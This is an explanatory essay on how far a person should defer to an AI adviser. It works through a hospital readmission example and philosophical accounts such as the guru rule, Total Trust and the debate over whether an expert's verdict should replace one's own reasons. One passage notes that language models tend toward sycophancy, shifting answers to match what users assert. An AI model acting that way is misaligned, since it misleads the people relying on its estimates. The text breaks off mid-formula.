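# How far to defer to an AI, given where its advantage comes from

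## Three reasons an AI adviser may be more accurate than you

Deferring to an AI means moving one's belief or decision towards its answer, slightly or completely, because the AI gave it. Philosophers have long asked how far a layperson should defer to an expert, and psychologists and statisticians have studied similar questions with doctors, forecasters and scoring rules. The question now applies to AI systems too, because they outdo people at many tasks. An AI may be the better judge because it knows the subject better, because it follows a sound method without lapses, or because it has facts that the person lacks. It is unclear whether the reason should affect how far the person defers, or whether only the AI's record of accuracy matters.

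### One question, three advisers

Suppose a ward doctor estimates that a patient going home this afternoon has a 20% chance of being readmitted within 30 days. The doctor then consults an AI, which estimates 40%. Suppose also that there are three versions of this AI, which all give the 40% estimate and have been equally accurate on past patients.

An AI adviser may be more accurate than a doctor because it has more medical knowledge. From the same chart, it flags that two of the patient's drugs, taken together, tend to damage the kidneys of someone her age. A second adviser has no more knowledge than the doctor but applies a fixed scoring rule the same way at four in the morning as at noon. A third has neither deeper knowledge nor a better method, but it uses a blood test result that arrived an hour ago, after the doctor last opened the record.

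An AI adviser may be more accurate than you because it has an advantage in knowledge, procedure or information. An adviser with a knowledge advantage understands the subject better, so it draws better conclusions from the same facts. One with a procedure advantage applies a stated or repeatable method more consistently or more thoroughly than you can. One with an information advantage has facts about the case that you lack because they are private, too new or too many to read.

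The LACE index is a real scoring rule of this kind. It adds up points for the length of the stay, how acute the admission was, the patient's other illnesses and her emergency department visits in the previous six months, and gives a score from 1 to 19. *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions* (Miller, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) compared the index with risk estimates by senior doctors, junior doctors and nurses for 359 patients, of whom 78 (22%) came back within 30 days. The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back had a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Senior doctors reached 0.689, junior doctors 0.641, nurses 0.628 and the LACE index 0.620. None of the human groups differed significantly from the index, though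 presumably they reached similar accuracy for quite different reasons. Machine learning has done somewhat better. In *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026), a deep-learning model built on the records of 216,221 patients reached 0.75 to 0.76.

The three advantages overlap. A scoring rule, for example, contains some medical knowledge, since somebody had to choose what it counts. A rough way to tell them apart is to give the doctor every fact about the patient that the AI has, and time to read it all. If the gap in accuracy closes, the AI's advantage was information. If it doesn't, the doctor can work through the AI's method slowly, step by step. Any gap that remains after that comes from knowledge.

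A modern language model often has all three advantages at once. It has learned medical facts in training, can follow a method its designers wrote down, and can retrieve documents about the case. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) includes the instructions for one such system, which predicts whether a patient will return within 15 days. The model has to compare the patient with two similar cases, write down three or four key factors, weigh any retrieved evidence for and against a return, and state two probabilities that add up to one. Someone who sees only the final number cannot tell how much of it came from training, the workflow or a retrieved document. *REACT-LLM* (2025), which also tests language models on readmission, uses a prompt that requires the model to answer with the number alone.

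### Where the division comes from

No standard source sets out all three advantages. They come from several literatures, most of which distinguish only two. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces differences between human and AI answers to unequal information or unequal capability in processing it. Information can be unequal in either direction. A radiologist can talk to the patient while the AI has only the scan, but a driving assistant has laser measurements that the driver lacks. *Reflection and Disagreement*, by the philosopher Adam Elga (2006), similarly separates deferring to an adviser's information from deferring to its judgement. Researchers who study how people can supervise more capable AI systems also distinguish gaps in information from gaps in capability.

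Other divisions are finer. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) sorts the differences between people and machine-learning models by task definition, input, internal processing and output. The closest match to the three reasons here is probably *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994), which lists separately the fidelity of the information system, the match between the forecaster and the environment, and the reliability with which the forecaster processes information. Those correspond fairly well to information, knowledge and procedure.

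*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting accuracy into systematic error (bias), valid signal (information) and random scatter (noise). This well-known split resembles the three reasons given here but isn't the same. A steady procedure mostly removes noise. But "information" in the model covers any signal a forecaster extracts, so a forecaster who reads the same newspaper with more understanding also has more information. The readmission example separates seeing more material from understanding the same material better, while this model counts both as information.

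This report lists procedure separately, rather than under capability or judgement as a twofold scheme would, because users can check a procedure by repeating it. A doctor can redo a sum of four items and see whether she gets the same result, but she can't temporarily acquire the adviser's understanding of kidney disease.

### Degrees of belief and records of accuracy

The doctor's 20% is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly she expects the patient to return, given her evidence. If the AI's estimate is 40% and she moves to 30%, she has moved half the distance to it. Researchers on advice would record this degree of deference as a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the AI and 1 if she adopts its answer. People vary across the whole range; *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes attitudes that run from using AI as an instrument to near-total deference.

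An adviser is well calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies. Of all the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of being readmitted, about 40 in 100 should be. The senior doctors in the study by Miller and colleagues ranked patients at least as well as the index did but were poorly calibrated. Their average estimate works out at about 35%, when 22% of the patients returned. A score such as LACE becomes a probability only when somebody counts how many of the patients who received it were readmitted. In *Predicting hospital readmission risk* (2021), 9% of patients with low scores came back, 15% of those with medium scores and 25% of those with high ones. For the physicians' own low, medium and high ratings, the figures were 12%, 14% and 21%, a trend too weak to rule out chance in a sample of about 200.

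Good calibration does not guarantee accuracy. Satopää and colleagues give the example of forecasters who state the probability that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should always say 25%, and will be perfectly calibrated. One who has seen the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and is just as well calibrated but much more useful. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), shows the difference: 0.1875 for the first forecaster and 0.125 for the second, where lower is better. A third forecaster has seen the first toss but mistakes an unrelated toss for the second one. She says 100% when both show heads and 0% otherwise. She has as much valid information as the second forecaster, but her Brier score is 0.25, worse than that of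 the forecaster who knows nothing. Mishandling good information can do harm, which is part of the case for fixed procedures.

An adviser's track record is how often its past answers to similar questions proved right or, if the answers were probabilities, how well they scored. The similarity of the questions matters a good deal. At least among people, track records give some indication of future accuracy. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) notes growing evidence that forecasters with a record of high accuracy tend to remain highly accurate.

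### Believing an AI and letting it decide

A probability does not tell the doctor what to do. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) puts the cost of a readmission in the United States at $15,000 to $17,000, and the cost of programmes to prevent one far lower. Suppose, to have round numbers, that a readmission costs $16,000 and that a follow-up programme costs $500 per patient and prevents one readmission in five. On money alone, the programme pays for itself when

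probability of return × 0.2 × $16,000 > $500,

that is, above about 16%. The doctor would enrol the patient at her own 20% and equally at the AI's 40%, so the advice can change her belief a great deal and her decision not at all. If the programme costs $1,000, the threshold rises to about 31%. Then her own estimate is against enrolling and the AI's is in favour, and if she meets it halfway, at 30%, she still just declines.

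Letting an AI decide goes further than believing it, because you also let it choose the goal. Rastogi and colleagues cite a hospital tool that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how much care they needed. Using costs this way contributed to worse care decisions for Black patients than for white patients. An administrator could reasonably have believed the tool's cost predictions and still refused to let it allocate care.

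### Two starting positions

On one view, an adviser's track record settles how far you should defer to it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) traces the argument for this view to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, but rejects its conclusion. If an adviser reliably outperforms you, the argument goes, you are most likely to reach a true belief by adopting its answer, and mixing in your own reasons only makes you less accurate. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions, an AI is right 90 times and a doctor 70 times. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the AI must be right in 20 more of those disagreements than the doctor. That holds whether the AI's lead comes from knowledge, procedure or information.

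Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. As evidence of reliability, they count past accuracy but also factors such as how the system fails, whether its inputs suit the task and who monitors it after an update. They point out that accuracy figures summarise past cases, so a person making a decision cannot tell from them whether the current answer is correct.

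The opposing view starts from that gap. In the example, if the doctor and the AI are both wrong on five questions, there are another five where the doctor is right and the AI is wrong. Overriding the AI every time would be foolish, but someone who could pick out those five would do better than the AI alone. On this view, knowing where the AI's advantage comes from helps a person find them, because she can better judge when the AI's past record will stop being a good guide, what she can add and what she can check.

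The LACE index, for example, had an AUC of 0.684 in the original research but 0.59 in *Prediction of 30-Day Readmission in Hospitalized Older Adults Using Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment*. Anyone who knows that the index counts other illnesses could have predicted that it would do worse on a ward where nearly everyone has several, because it can't separate patients who all score high. Miller and colleagues offer much the same explanation for the weak result in their own hospital. The doctor can also see what the index leaves out, such as the news that the patient's daughter is moving away. But an AI that has read every note on the ward may already have that information. The doctor can check the new blood test herself in a minute, while checking the claim about the two drugs may take her an evening in the library.

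Even advisers with almost the same score can differ in ways that matter to their users. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to forecast news events under five reward formulas. Two of the resulting forecasters had Brier scores of 0.1648 and 0.1653 on 965 new questions, but the researchers estimate that one owed more of its improvement to information and the other more to reduced noise. They suggest that noise matters less when a user can average many forecasts, and that a steadier forecaster is better for someone who acts on a single one. The estimates depend on a statistical model, and most of the comparison is based on one training run per formula.

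Lange recommends strong deference by default, except when the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the person has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. A defender of the track record can accept much of this and reply that it calls for more specific records. If the index does badly with older patients, a hospital can keep a separate record for them. After all, the person who claims to see an exception is less accurate than the AI, and plausible reasons for an exception are easy to find. But narrow records often contain too few cases. Few hospitals will have a useful record for women of the patient's age, on those two drugs, whose blood test came back within the hour, so the doctor has to choose between the general figure and her own reasoning about where the AI's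 40% came from.

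## Deferring to an adviser's information and deferring to its judgement

The ward doctor can ask which facts the AI used to reach its 40% and, separately, how well it reasoned from them. Elga builds a theory of deference on that distinction, with a local weather forecaster as the main example. Someone who simply adopts the forecaster's probability of rain trusts her information, because he assumes that she has every relevant fact he has and more. He also trusts her judgement, Elga's word for how she forms opinions from her information. Either kind of trust can fail without the other, and the right response depends on which one has failed.

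### Experts and gurus

In Elga's terms, you treat an adviser as an expert if you defer completely to both her information and her judgement. Write P for your probabilities, P′ for the adviser's and H for any claim within her subject. Then

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H),

where the bar means "given that". If the forecaster's probability of rain is 60%, yours becomes 60% too, whatever it was before.

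Now suppose that you have been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster doesn't know this, and her probability of rain is 5%. If you adopted her 5%, you would throw away the most important fact about the day. If you ignored her, you would throw away everything she knows about the weather. Elga's answer is that you should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. He calls an adviser whom you treat in this way a guru, and the rule becomes

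P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is all the information that you have and she lacks. Say that she would put rain at 60% if she learned of the seeding (the figure is only for illustration). Then you should believe 60%. Your own view of how well seeding works doesn't come into it. Even if you would have guessed 90%, you have deferred to her on what the evidence supports, and the seeding is part of the evidence.

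Her 5% and her 60% can belong to one consistent set of opinions. Perhaps she thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody is seeding the clouds, and puts rain at 4.4% if nobody is. Then

0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 4.4% ≈ 5%.

Her forecast already included the 60%, but that figure hardly affects the result because she thinks seeding so unlikely. Someone who averaged her 5% with his own 90% would be combining a number that barely reflects the seeding with an amateur's guess about its effect.

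Following the guru rule requires more trust than it first seems to. Elga notes that almost any fact could bear on the weather, so someone who treats a forecaster as an authority on rain may end up deferring to her on how to weigh any evidence. But a good meteorologist might know very little about cloud seeding. Similarly, the doctor might know that the patient, an old woman living alone, has a daughter who is moving away. An AI that is excellent with blood tests could be a poor judge of what that means for her.

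The same two kinds of trust explain an older puzzle about a person's own future beliefs. Under the Reflection Principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984, you should treat your future self as an expert. If you know that tomorrow you will be 25% confident of rain, you should be 25% confident now. Critics found counterexamples in which the future self has worse judgement or less information. Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and sure that he can drive, but he doubts the judgement he will have then, so he has no reason to be sure now. Joe remembers having sushi for breakfast but expects to have forgotten it in a year. Since he expects to lose only information, he can still treat his future self as a guru who would agree about the sushi if given this morning's memories.

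Deferring to an adviser who has lost track of time requires a separate correction. Elga imagines someone without a watch who is waiting for a train. He is 50% confident that it will ever come, and certain that if it does, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes he can't tell whether the hour has passed, so his confidence has dropped to, say, 40%. Foreseeing this drop gives him no reason to lower his confidence at the start. He should instead defer to what he would believe after 55 minutes if he knew that exactly 55 minutes had passed. A language model that has no clock and only old training data is in a similar position, and the user can often correct this by telling it the date.

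### Hall's two kinds of expert

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, had already drawn a related distinction between analyst-experts and database-experts while discussing objective chance, such as the chance that an atom will decay within the hour. He describes an analyst-expert as "particularly good at evaluating the relevance of one proposition to another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance*). You should match your probability to the one an analyst-expert gives conditional on your evidence, which is the same as the guru rule. You can adopt a database-expert's probability as it stands because, as the name suggests, the facts the expert has already include yours.

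Hall's labels describe what makes an adviser worth hearing, and Elga's formulas describe what to do with the advice, but the labels don't correspond exactly to the formulas. A large database is no use if its owner reasons badly, so you can adopt a database-expert's probability only if its judgement is at least decent.

For AI advisers, the distinction matters most when the person learns something new. In the version where the hospital AI reasons no better than the doctor but has seen a later blood test, suppose she then hears about the daughter. She can tell the AI and use its new estimate, or read the blood test and work out the answer herself. Both should lead to about the same answer, since she and the AI reason equally well. If the AI's advantage is medical knowledge, she keeps the benefit of it only by telling the AI, because she could read everything the AI read and still miss what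 the two drugs do together.

### Advisers with imperfect judgement

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If the forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad. Even a perfect adviser wouldn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain that you are good at recognising perfect advisers.

His example of bad judgement is a forecaster who has plenty of meteorological information but is dead drunk. Telling her about the seeding does little good. You would do better to reverse the guru rule by taking her charts and reading them yourself or giving them to a sober colleague. If you can't get the charts, you can treat her forecast as one more piece of evidence and ask how often it has rained when she gave a 60% chance of rain while drunk.

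For such cases, Elga proposes a general rule. If you disagree with an adviser about a yes-or-no question, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. For two equally good judges that is 50%, so he calls the rule the equal weight view, though it also covers better and worse judges. In the earlier example, the AI gets 90 answers right and the doctor gets 70. They disagree on 30 questions, and the AI is right on 25 of those. When the doctor finds that the AI disagrees with her, she should therefore give herself a one-in-six chance of being right.

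He defends the rule by arguing that any other policy lets you manufacture a track record. In his example, you and a friend, who you think is as good a judge as you, call the winners of a long series of horse races, and nobody tells you the results. If you could reasonably be 70% confident of your own call in each disagreement, you could become extremely confident that your friend had made most of the mistakes. That would be absurd, because you have learned nothing about who won. A doctor could easily make this error with an AI. If she settles each disagreement by her own judgement and counts the AI's "mistakes", she ends up with a tally of her own opinions, which only outcomes, such as which patients came back, can correct.

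The rule also takes account of the circumstances of the disagreement. Two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one works out that each owes $28 while the other gets $280. The first friend can reasonably favour her own answer, because even before doing the sum she would have expected to be right if the other answer struck her as insane. The same could hold for the doctor. Suppose six of the AI's 30 contrary answers struck her as absurd, and she was right on four of those six. Then she should give her own answer a two-in-three chance of being right when the AI's looks absurd, but only a one-in-24 chance otherwise. If the AI gives her answer almost no chance, though, the situation is more symmetrical, and she has to check who was right in similar cases before.

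Elga offers no method for rating an adviser's judgement. He thinks the question is as vast as asking when evidence supports a hypothesis, and that the answer differs from field to field. In some fields, an independent rating may not exist. You can rate a friend's multiplication by her training and past results without knowing the answer to the disputed problem. But Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion, also disagree about souls, rights and much else. If Ann sets all of that aside, she has no settled opinion left about how good a judge Beth is. An AI's users could have the same difficulty rating its moral or political advice, even if it has a good record in chemistry.

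Elga doesn't divide judgement any further, but his cases suggest that it combines knowledge with a procedure for applying it. The drunken forecaster still knows meteorology but applies it badly, whereas a sober trainee with the same charts would apply what she knows carefully but know too little. The difference doesn't matter for the formulas, since you shouldn't copy either person's P′, but it helps with the rating that Elga leaves open. If you ask the forecaster the same question three times and get three different answers from the same charts, her procedure is at fault. The trainee may give the same wrong answer every time. Most of the circumstances that Elga lists for a dispute over multiplication, such as the amount of scratch paper, the coffee each person drank and a habit of forgetting to carry ones, are also clues to procedure. An outsider can notice them without knowing more than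 the two people doing the sum.

There is also a technical reason to separate the two. The formulas assume that the adviser has a single, consistent set of probabilities, and standard probability theory assumes that whoever holds them has already seen every logical consequence of her beliefs, so she never makes a mistake in arithmetic. Elga avoids this second assumption by treating arithmetical claims as if they were ordinary uncertain facts. But an AI that answers 35% on one run and 45% on the next, from the same record, has no single P′ to adopt. The average over many runs is probably the nearest substitute, but averaging removes only the scatter between runs and doesn't correct a consistent error, such as a misunderstanding of the drugs.

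### Experts who doubt their own expertise

Deference is also difficult when advisers are unsure whether they are the right people to ask. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest and show that rules like Reflection can't handle them. In a weather version of one of their examples, you know that either Nora is the better forecaster and it will rain, or Sam is the better forecaster and it will stay dry, and you think the two possibilities are equally likely. Nora gives the first possibility 90%, and Sam gives the second 80%. "The expert" is whichever of them is the better forecaster.

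If you suppose that Nora is the expert, you must be 100% sure, on that supposition, that she is. But Reflection requires you to adopt all her opinions, including her own 90% confidence that she is the expert, and you can't do both. Under Reflection, then, nobody could defer to experts who might doubt themselves, and that includes most sensible people.

A popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. This resembles the guru rule, with her expertise as the extra fact X, and it removes the contradiction because Nora would then be certain as well. Dorst and colleagues object that it allows deference to advisers whom nobody should trust. Suppose instead that Nora and Sam each give only 20% to the possibility in which they are the expert. Each would still become certain of the truth on learning who the expert was, so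 you can satisfy New Reflection. But until then, whoever is the expert thinks the truth is unlikely. You would be sure to lose an even $1 bet on rain if you let the expert choose your side, whereas you would break even on average if you chose for yourself.

On their own account, you defer to an expert when, for every decision, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. They compare this to granting power of attorney, since the decisions still serve your goals. With the original numbers, the expert picks the winning side of the bet whether or not it rains, so you should let the expert choose, even though you couldn't consistently adopt the expert's opinions.

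Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

your estimate of a quantity, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is at least t.

The condition must hold for every quantity and every threshold t. They also prove that you meet it exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Roughly, a measure is reasonable if you expect to do best on it by reporting what you really believe.

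An adviser's better record on one measure of accuracy doesn't settle how far to defer to it. Dorst and colleagues give a small example in which the expert has the better Brier score, yet Total Trust fails. In a version with an AI, an event happens 40% of the time, and a person who knows nothing more always says 40%. The AI says 90% on half of all occasions, and the event then follows 80% of the time. On the other half it says 40%, and the event never follows. The AI is more accurate, with an expected Brier score of 0.165 against the person's 0.24. Now suppose a ticket costs 85 cents and pays $1 if the event happens. The person would decline it at 40%. The AI's 90% is a reason to buy, but tickets bought on that advice are worth 80 cents on average, so the person would lose an average of 5 cents per ticket and does better without the AI for this decision.

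A doctor who considers a risky treatment only above some high probability is in much the same position as the ticket buyer. Even if she knows that the AI has the better overall score, she may have good reason not to let it decide at that threshold. A record of how often the event follows each probability the AI gives would help. If the event happens 80% of the time when the AI says 90%, she can read its 90% as 80% and decide for herself.

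### Trust limited to some questions

Most deference is limited in scope. Dorst and colleagues point out that you would trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Their account is easily adapted to deference on a single question. You defer to an adviser on a question if you would let her probabilities settle any decision whose outcome depends only on the answer.

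*Local Trust*, a post in a series based on their paper, has a worked example. Alice forecasts rain with one of four probabilities.

| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day in 15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1 day in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 days in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 day in 5 | 0% |

Overall it rains on 40% of days. When Alice says 75%, you should believe 70%, so you shouldn't simply adopt her forecast. But on the days when she says 75% or more, it rains 75% of the time, because the days when she is certain of rain offset her slight overconfidence on the others. She therefore passes the threshold test, and you would do at least as well letting her decide any bet on rain as deciding without a forecast.

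If a ticket costs 72 cents and pays $1 when it rains, and you know only the 40% base rate, you would never buy it and would gain nothing. If Alice decides for you, she buys on the 40% of days when she says 75% or 100%, and you gain an average of 1.2 cents a day. If you hear her forecast and decide for yourself, you buy only when she says 100%, and you gain nearly 1.9 cents a day. So you can add something even to an adviser who is better than you across the board. Here you add knowledge of how her forecasts tend to err, which she can lack despite being an expert on rain.

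In practice, people can easily overlook that an AI may deserve trust only on certain questions. The hospital AI may have earned trust in predicting whether a patient will return within 30 days. But the decision to enrol her in a follow-up programme also depends on how often the programme prevents a return, and a good record of predicting returns is no evidence that the AI can estimate this. The doctor can use the AI's probability of return and find the programme's success rate elsewhere.

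Philosophers also use "local" in another sense. In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow calls deference local when you match the expert's probability for a single claim once you learn that one number, and global when you match her probabilities given her entire set of opinions. He proves that the two differ only in a very peculiar kind of case, in which the possibilities form a ring and the expert always splits her confidence equally between the actual one and the next. So it should seldom matter that people who consult an AI usually see only one number.

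A second adviser creates a more serious complication. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses another of Gallow's results, about someone who plans to adopt the number of either forecaster, A or B, on hearing that one alone, and to average the two on hearing both. This plan is consistent only if she is sure that the forecasters will agree. Suppose that neither ever goes below 1%, and that A says 1%. B may say 1% or something higher, so the average is never below 1% and is sometimes above it. On hearing A alone, she should therefore already believe slightly more than 1%, rather than adopt A's number. Schwarz takes this as a neat refutation of the view that equally good judges should meet in the middle. Elga avoids at least the simplest version of the objection, because he denies that his view generally requires averaging. The objection could still apply to a doctor with two AI systems if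 she adopts each one's number when she has only that one and averages them when she has both.

### Telling an AI what you know

The guru rule is only useful if you can find out what the adviser would think given X. A doctor can't put follow-up questions to a printed forecast or the LACE index, but can type the news about the daughter into a language model and ask again. The second answer looks like P′(H | X), but it may not be, for several reasons.

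Telling an adviser X is different from X being true, because she might not believe you. If the forecaster thinks your story about seeding the clouds is as likely to be a joke as not, she will answer about 32%, halfway between the 60% she would give if it were true and the 4.4% she would give if it were not. That is a sensible reply to a stranger's claim, but you know that you seeded the clouds, so you should still believe 60%. It is therefore better to ask her to suppose that X is true than to tell her that it is.

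Language models can also err in the other direction, because they tend to go along with what users assert or seem to want, which researchers call sycophancy. A doctor who writes "I think 40% is too high, because her daughter visits every day" has given the AI both a fact and an opinion. If the estimate falls to 25%, she can't tell which of them changed it, and she may be deferring to her own opinion. She would learn more by adding the visits to the patient's record, without comment, and asking the AI the original question in a new conversation.

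She also has to give the AI all of her extra information, which is what X stands for in the formula. People who dislike an answer naturally think first of the facts that count against it. If a doctor mentions the daily visits but leaves out that the patient has stopped taking her tablets, she will get a lower number that nobody should adopt, even if the AI weighs the visits perfectly.

The doctor can test some of this. Repeating a fact that is already in the record shouldn't change the estimate by more than the usual variation between runs. She can also ask for three estimates in separate conversations, one with no mention of the daughter's plans, one that supposes the daughter is moving away and one that supposes she is staying. The first should lie between the other two, just as the forecaster's 5% lay between 4.4% and 60%. If the AI answers 40%, 55% and 45%, its answers can't all come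 from one consistent set of probabilities, and the doctor has no reason to treat the 55% as what it would believe if it learned that the daughter was leaving. Answers of 40%, 55% and 35% are consistent, and they imply that the AI has in effect assumed a 25% chance that she is leaving. But a consistent AI can still be wrong about how much a daughter's move affects the outcome. To rely on its estimate of that effect, the doctor needs either outcomes from similar patients or some other ground for trusting its judgement on family circumstances.

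Some of what the doctor knows may also be hard to type, such as the patient's colour this morning or the way the patient hesitated when asked about her pills. The guru rule covers these facts too, so the doctor should believe what the AI would believe if it had been in the room. She cannot ask the AI what that is, so she has to guess, using her own judgement about what the hesitation means.

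## Whether a more knowledgeable AI's verdict should replace your own reasons

In those cases the doctor knew something that the AI didn't. Suppose instead that she knows only what is in the patient's chart, which the AI has also read and understands better. The AI puts the chance of a return at 40%, and she puts it at 20% because the chart shows that the patient walks well, has a clean wound and had a smooth last stay. Some philosophers think that a better judge's verdict replaces reasons like these, and others think that the doctor should weigh the verdict alongside them.

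### The argument from track records

Zagzebski defended replacement in a 2012 book, adapting an idea Raz had developed for political authority. When the law tells you to stop at a red light, you still know you are in a hurry, but your hurry no longer counts as a reason to keep driving. As Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief likewise gives you a reason to share it and stops your other reasons on the question from counting. In her view, you may treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

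Raz gives the main argument for letting an authority's verdict replace your own reasons. If you form your own view and then give the authority's answer some extra weight, your error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where that weight changes your mind, but stays the same where you keep your own answer. So you do best by deferring every time. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about three-quarters of the time, so they are right in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases.

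Raz's argument is easy to check with numbers. Let an AI be right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and you on 70%, and let your errors be independent, so that the AI is no likelier to be wrong when you are. Out of 100 questions you can then expect this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

You disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of them, or 79%. In the earlier example it was right in 25 of 30 disagreements, because you shared five mistakes instead of three. If you overrule the AI in a random half of the disagreements, you get 80 answers right instead of 90, and if you overrule it in a random tenth, you get 88. Overruling it helps only if you have a special reason to think that this is one of the seven disagreements in which the AI is wrong.

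### Weighing the verdict with everything else

The rival view is that an expert's verdict is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy all defend some form of this view, which philosophers call the total evidence view. Lackey compares experts to expert witnesses. Jurors hear experts from both sides and weigh their testimony, rather than being told to believe whatever a witness believes.

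Much of the dispute is about absurd advice. In Zagzebski's own example, your doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour until you die. She answers that you have more trust in your belief that you shouldn't do this than in your belief that the doctor is a good guide to your health, so you may stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey objects that you can notice the absurdity only by weighing the advice against what you already know about pills, which replacement rules out. She also worries about people who don't notice the absurdity. Someone who grew up in a cult may conscientiously judge that its leader is the best guide to the truth, and replacement would then make it rational for that person to believe the leader.

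Lackey gives two answers to the track-record argument. First, you could do as well as the rats while still weighing the authority's word against your other reasons, as long as its word always outweighed them. Second, some policies do better than the rats, such as following the authority except when you are certain it is wrong.

Whether that exception helps depends on how reliably your certainty indicates that you are right. In a disagreement the odds are 27 to 7 against you, so overruling the AI when you feel certain helps only if you feel certain almost four times as often when you are right as when the AI is. Suppose you feel certain in 60% of the disagreements where you are right and 20% of those where the AI is. Your certainty is then evidence that you are right, but acting on it still leaves you with fewer right answers, because you correct 4.2 of the AI's mistakes and reject 5.4 of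 its right answers. If you feel certain in only 10% of the cases where the AI is right, you reject 2.7 and end up with 91.5 right answers out of 100. Few people know their own percentages, and finding them out takes a record of past disagreements.

Another suggestion, by Arnon Keren, is to suspend judgement in some of the disagreements. If you did so in all 34, you would make only three mistakes instead of ten, but you would leave a third of the questions unanswered. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, suspending judgement amounts to saying 50% and scores 0.25, while giving the AI's answer a probability of 79% scores about 0.16.

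The total evidence view does better on confidence than on answers, because your own opinion never changes which answer you should pick but should change how sure you are. When you and the AI agree, you are both right in 63 cases out of 66, or 95%. When you disagree, the AI is right in 79%. Someone who replaces her opinion with the AI's and relies on its overall record will be 90% sure every time. If an operation is worth its risks only when the diagnosis is at least 85% certain, she will operate whether or not her own diagnosis agrees, when she ought to hold off if it doesn't. Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), raises a related objection, that replacement gives especially problematic results when the person and the authority already share a belief.

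### Narrower versions of replacement

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited form of replacement that rests on defeaters rather than track records. A defeater is a reason to withdraw trust from a source, or to think its conclusion false, in a particular case. If some widgets look red and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on them, their look no longer supports the belief that they are red. Constantin and Grundmann think an expert's belief similarly undercuts your own evidence, because it indicates that a better judge has already evaluated that evidence, so you should stop relying on it directly. The doctor's reasons were all in the chart. If the AI has taken them into account, she counts them twice when she uses them to lower its 40% figure.

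Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that your own reasons still count if you have grounds for thinking that the expert missed them, that the verdict depends on matters outside the expert's field, or that the evidence allows several equally reasonable answers. You can therefore still reject some absurd advice. If a doctor prescribed 40,000 pills an hour, you could refuse because you know, without any medical training, that nobody can swallow that many. If a brain scan convinced the doctor that you felt no pain, but you did feel it, you could trust your own experience.

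Sounding absurd isn't enough reason to reject a claim, because true claims can sound absurd to a layperson. Grundmann's example is a rope tied tightly around the equator. If 12 metres are added and the rope is raised evenly all the way round, most people guess that it will barely leave the ground, but it will sit 1.9 metres above it (12 divided by 2π). The more an AI's knowledge exceeds yours, the more often you should expect its correct answers to sound absurd to you.

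Constantin and Grundmann's argument is persuasive when the expert has weighed the shared evidence correctly, but experts sometimes make mistakes. If two people add up the same column of figures, each should be more confident when their totals match, even though they have the same evidence. That is why agreement raised the figure to 95% in the example. The doctor's reading of the chart may add little to a much better reader's, but it adds something if the two don't make the same mistakes.

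Bokros (2021), whose model Lange cites in favour of weighing, accepts more of the track-record argument than Lackey does. If you could reliably spot the AI's mistakes on certain questions, Bokros replies, then you would be the better judge of those questions and the AI wouldn't be your authority on them. The exception is a fact that the AI lacks, where the guru rule does better than copying its answer. But you are never quite certain who the better judge is, and Bokros builds that doubt into a formula:

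new probability = w × (AI's probability) + (1 − w) × (your own),

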